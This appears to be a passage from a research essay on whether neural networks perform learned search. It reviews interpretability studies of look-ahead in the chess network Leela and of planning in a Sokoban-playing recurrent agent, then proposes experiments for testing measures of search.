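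This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary play, since the researchers selected positions likely to require looking ahead. In 83% of their puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to. The results were weaker for the rest of their puzzles.

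Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether Leela compares several lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela considers more than one sequence of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. Considering several sequences brings Leela closer to search, but a search would also have to score them and use the scores to choose a move.

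Looking ahead doesn't always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds a correct solution and then loses it, and argues that learned priors override the look-ahead. A measure based on the final move would count such a puzzle only as a failure. The layer at which the answer settles could also be misleading, because a late change in the answer might come from the priors overriding the look-ahead.

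### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine a recurrent network called DRC, which learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what each move does. It has three layers and runs them three times before each move, which makes nine layers in sequence. Its hidden state carries over to the next move.

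In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the activations at each square. One predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, form routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers built 200 levels in which it could take either a short route or a long one. They made it walk the long route in 98.8% of cases by adding vectors to the activations in the last layer. In 200 similar levels, they made it push a box the long way round in 80.6% of cases. Random vectors of similar size worked in 28% of cases in the first test and 4% in the second.

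Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that such a classifier could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They also gave the agent "thinking steps" at the start of a level, during which it kept seeing the same position and its moves had no effect. Six of these steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and the plan that the classifier read from the activations became longer and more accurate. Levels that the agent solved only with more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions.

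The agent has learned to gain planning time by sometimes walking in a circle before touching any box, although every move reduces its reward. Its plans are worse than usual when it starts a circle, and they improve about 60% faster per move during one. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

None of this settles whether the agent searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. In 2024 they found no sign that the network represents the value of each plan, and concluded with low confidence that it doesn't search in this sense. A year later, a partly different team worked out the mechanism from the network's weights.

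Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number per square, store planned moves. The network starts short pieces of a path next to boxes and targets, then lengthens them one square at a time from both ends. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases the pieces that led to it. If a box has two possible routes, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied the strength of the connections that lengthen paths by 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

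This comes closest to a loop that generates, scores and selects options, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The scoring is unusual, though, because the agent loses 0.1 points per move in training, yet the values in these channels don't reflect the length of a path. Shorter paths usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. It is therefore debatable whether the network has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

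Much of this planning extends beyond a single step. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the agent solved 57.6% fewer levels, compared with 10.5% fewer when they did the same to the other 37 channels. But a plan can also form within one forward pass. The 2024 study included a feed-forward network, which has no memory and must compute its plan from scratch before every move. A classifier could read long-term plans from this network's activations about as well as from the recurrent network's. The feed-forward network solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent network solved 77%.

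Comparable results for language models are rare. Jenner and colleagues mention work that partly recovered future tokens from a model's hidden states, but that work did not focus on whether these states influence the current token. In 2026, Arghal and colleagues reconstructed grids from a language model's activations, showing that the model represents its situation. The same year, Balcells and colleagues inserted beliefs, showing that a representation can have a causal role. Neither study shows that a model compares options.

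### Where do the bits come from?

NicholasKees and janus ask where the bits of optimization come from when a system narrows many candidates down to one. The Searcher gets all ten of its bits by scoring candidates. Another system might use a learned rule to discard 992 of the 1,024 candidates at once, then score the remaining 32, getting five bits from the rule and five from scoring. Training produced the rule, as it might produce the Table, but unlike a stored answer, the rule can also apply to new inputs.

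People narrow the options in similar ways. Strong chess players remember real positions better than novices do because they see familiar groups of pieces as units. This advantage disappears when the pieces are on random squares. Strong players can also look for threats first. Any good plan has to deal with a serious threat, so finding one rules out a huge number of plans before the player considers them.

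The Sokoban agent's method has the same effect. Suppose an agent has to cross an empty 8-by-8 grid from one corner to the opposite corner by one of the 3,432 shortest routes. A wall on the square in the fourth row and fourth column blocks 1,400 of them, which narrows the choice by 0.76 bits. A planner that lists routes has to discard all 1,400, but one that stores a number for each direction at each square has only 256 numbers, and a negative value at the wall can affect every blocked route. It isn't obvious whether the second planner has considered 3,432 options, 256 or none, so a measure that counts candidates has no definite value.

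Compression also makes search harder to find. NicholasKees and janus warn that experiments often test for candidates in one particular format, so a negative result is weak evidence against search in general. In the Sokoban studies, for example, the 2024 team looked for a separate value for each plan and found none, but the 2025 team argued that the strength of the planned moves works somewhat like a value.

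One proposal is to look for the target of the search instead of its candidates. A general search procedure takes its target as an input, and the part of the network that supplies it may be separate from the rest. If researchers could replace only that part, as one would replace *f* in the Searcher, and the network then found good solutions to the new problem, this would be strong evidence of search.

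### A grandmaster with one second to move

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that most networks won't contain a clean search procedure. It compares them to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster has no time to explore a tree of moves and relies on habits that came partly from exploring such trees in the past, so the choice resembles the result of a search. A network might combine many such heuristics with fragments of real search, such as looking a few moves ahead along the most promising line.

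The post predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess or the knapsack problem (filling a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit) won't solve them by repeating one simple procedure. Leela seems to fit this prediction, since its use of look-ahead varies a lot between positions. The recurrent Sokoban agent doesn't fit it well, because it lengthens every path with the same few operations, but the post makes an exception for recurrent networks. The feed-forward Sokoban network would be a fairer test, if someone could work out its algorithm in the same detail.

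If the post is right, there is no sharp boundary between models that search and models that don't, and a numerical measure makes more sense than a yes-or-no test. Such a measure would also be harder to check, because one that works in Sokoban could still fail on a language model. According to the post, findings about toy networks are likely to transfer poorly to large ones, since the mixture of heuristics can differ from one task to the next.

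### Changing the planning without changing the behaviour

The Sokoban researchers counted the positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in each level, and found little or no correlation with the number of thinking steps their agent needed. This is at most weak evidence against search, because A* examines positions one after another, whereas the agent extends many paths at the same time. The agent's thinking time should therefore depend more on the length of the solution than on the number of alternatives, which is roughly what they found.

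To test a measure better, researchers could vary the number of thinking steps while keeping the behaviour the same, using only levels in which the agent makes identical moves after zero, two, four or six steps. A good measure of search, summed over these steps, should rise while the plan is developing and level off once it is complete. As a control, they could switch off the path-lengthening connections during the thinking steps, again keeping only levels with the same moves. The network would then run for just as long with much less planning. If the score still rose just as much, it would be measuring running time, like a score that is the same for the Searcher and the Wasteful Shortcut.

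The definitions of the measures already suggest how some of them would do:

| Measure | Likely result with more thinking steps |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits | no change, because the moves are the same |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | no change, for the same reason |
| Opaque serial depth | rises with every step, even when the plan is complete |
| Divergence from a small head, at the final step | falls, because the earlier hidden state already contains the move |
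| Hidden-state prediction, added up over all steps | could rise while the plan develops, then level off |

Hidden-state prediction, which scores how hard a network's own activations are to predict, is the most interesting candidate. It couldn't separate the Searcher from the Table because every new input was unpredictable. During thinking steps the input stays the same, so any remaining unpredictability in the activations might reflect changes in the plan or changes unrelated to planning, which is why the control matters.

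Leela has no thinking steps, but researchers could compare pairs of positions with the same best move. In one position of each pair, removing the attention weight between the two destination squares would make Leela miss the move, and in the other, removing it would make no difference. A measure of search should usually be higher for the first position. This test would be weaker because the positions would also differ in other ways.

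With in-context gradient descent, we can set the number of steps exactly. In the earlier examples, 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4. A network that takes one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.3 brings *W* to 1.5. A network that takes two steps with a rate of 0.2 brings it to 1 and then to 1.5. Both networks predict 4.5 for an input of 3, and their predictions match whatever the example outputs are, as long as the two example inputs are 1 and 2. Every behavioural measure must therefore give them the same score, while counting the layers that affect the answer gives 1 for the first network and 2 for the second.

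It isn't obvious which result is right. The second network performs two steps, and its answer depends on both. But one step would have been enough, so a measure based on the shortest program that produces the answers should give both networks the same score. Researchers would have to decide before the test whether to measure the search a network performs or the search its answers require.

Looped transformers could provide a similar control for language models. Researchers could run the same layers more times per token and compare only the tokens that stay the same. They would still have to find out whether the extra loops do any planning. In Sokoban, that took several years of work on a network with 1.3 million parameters.
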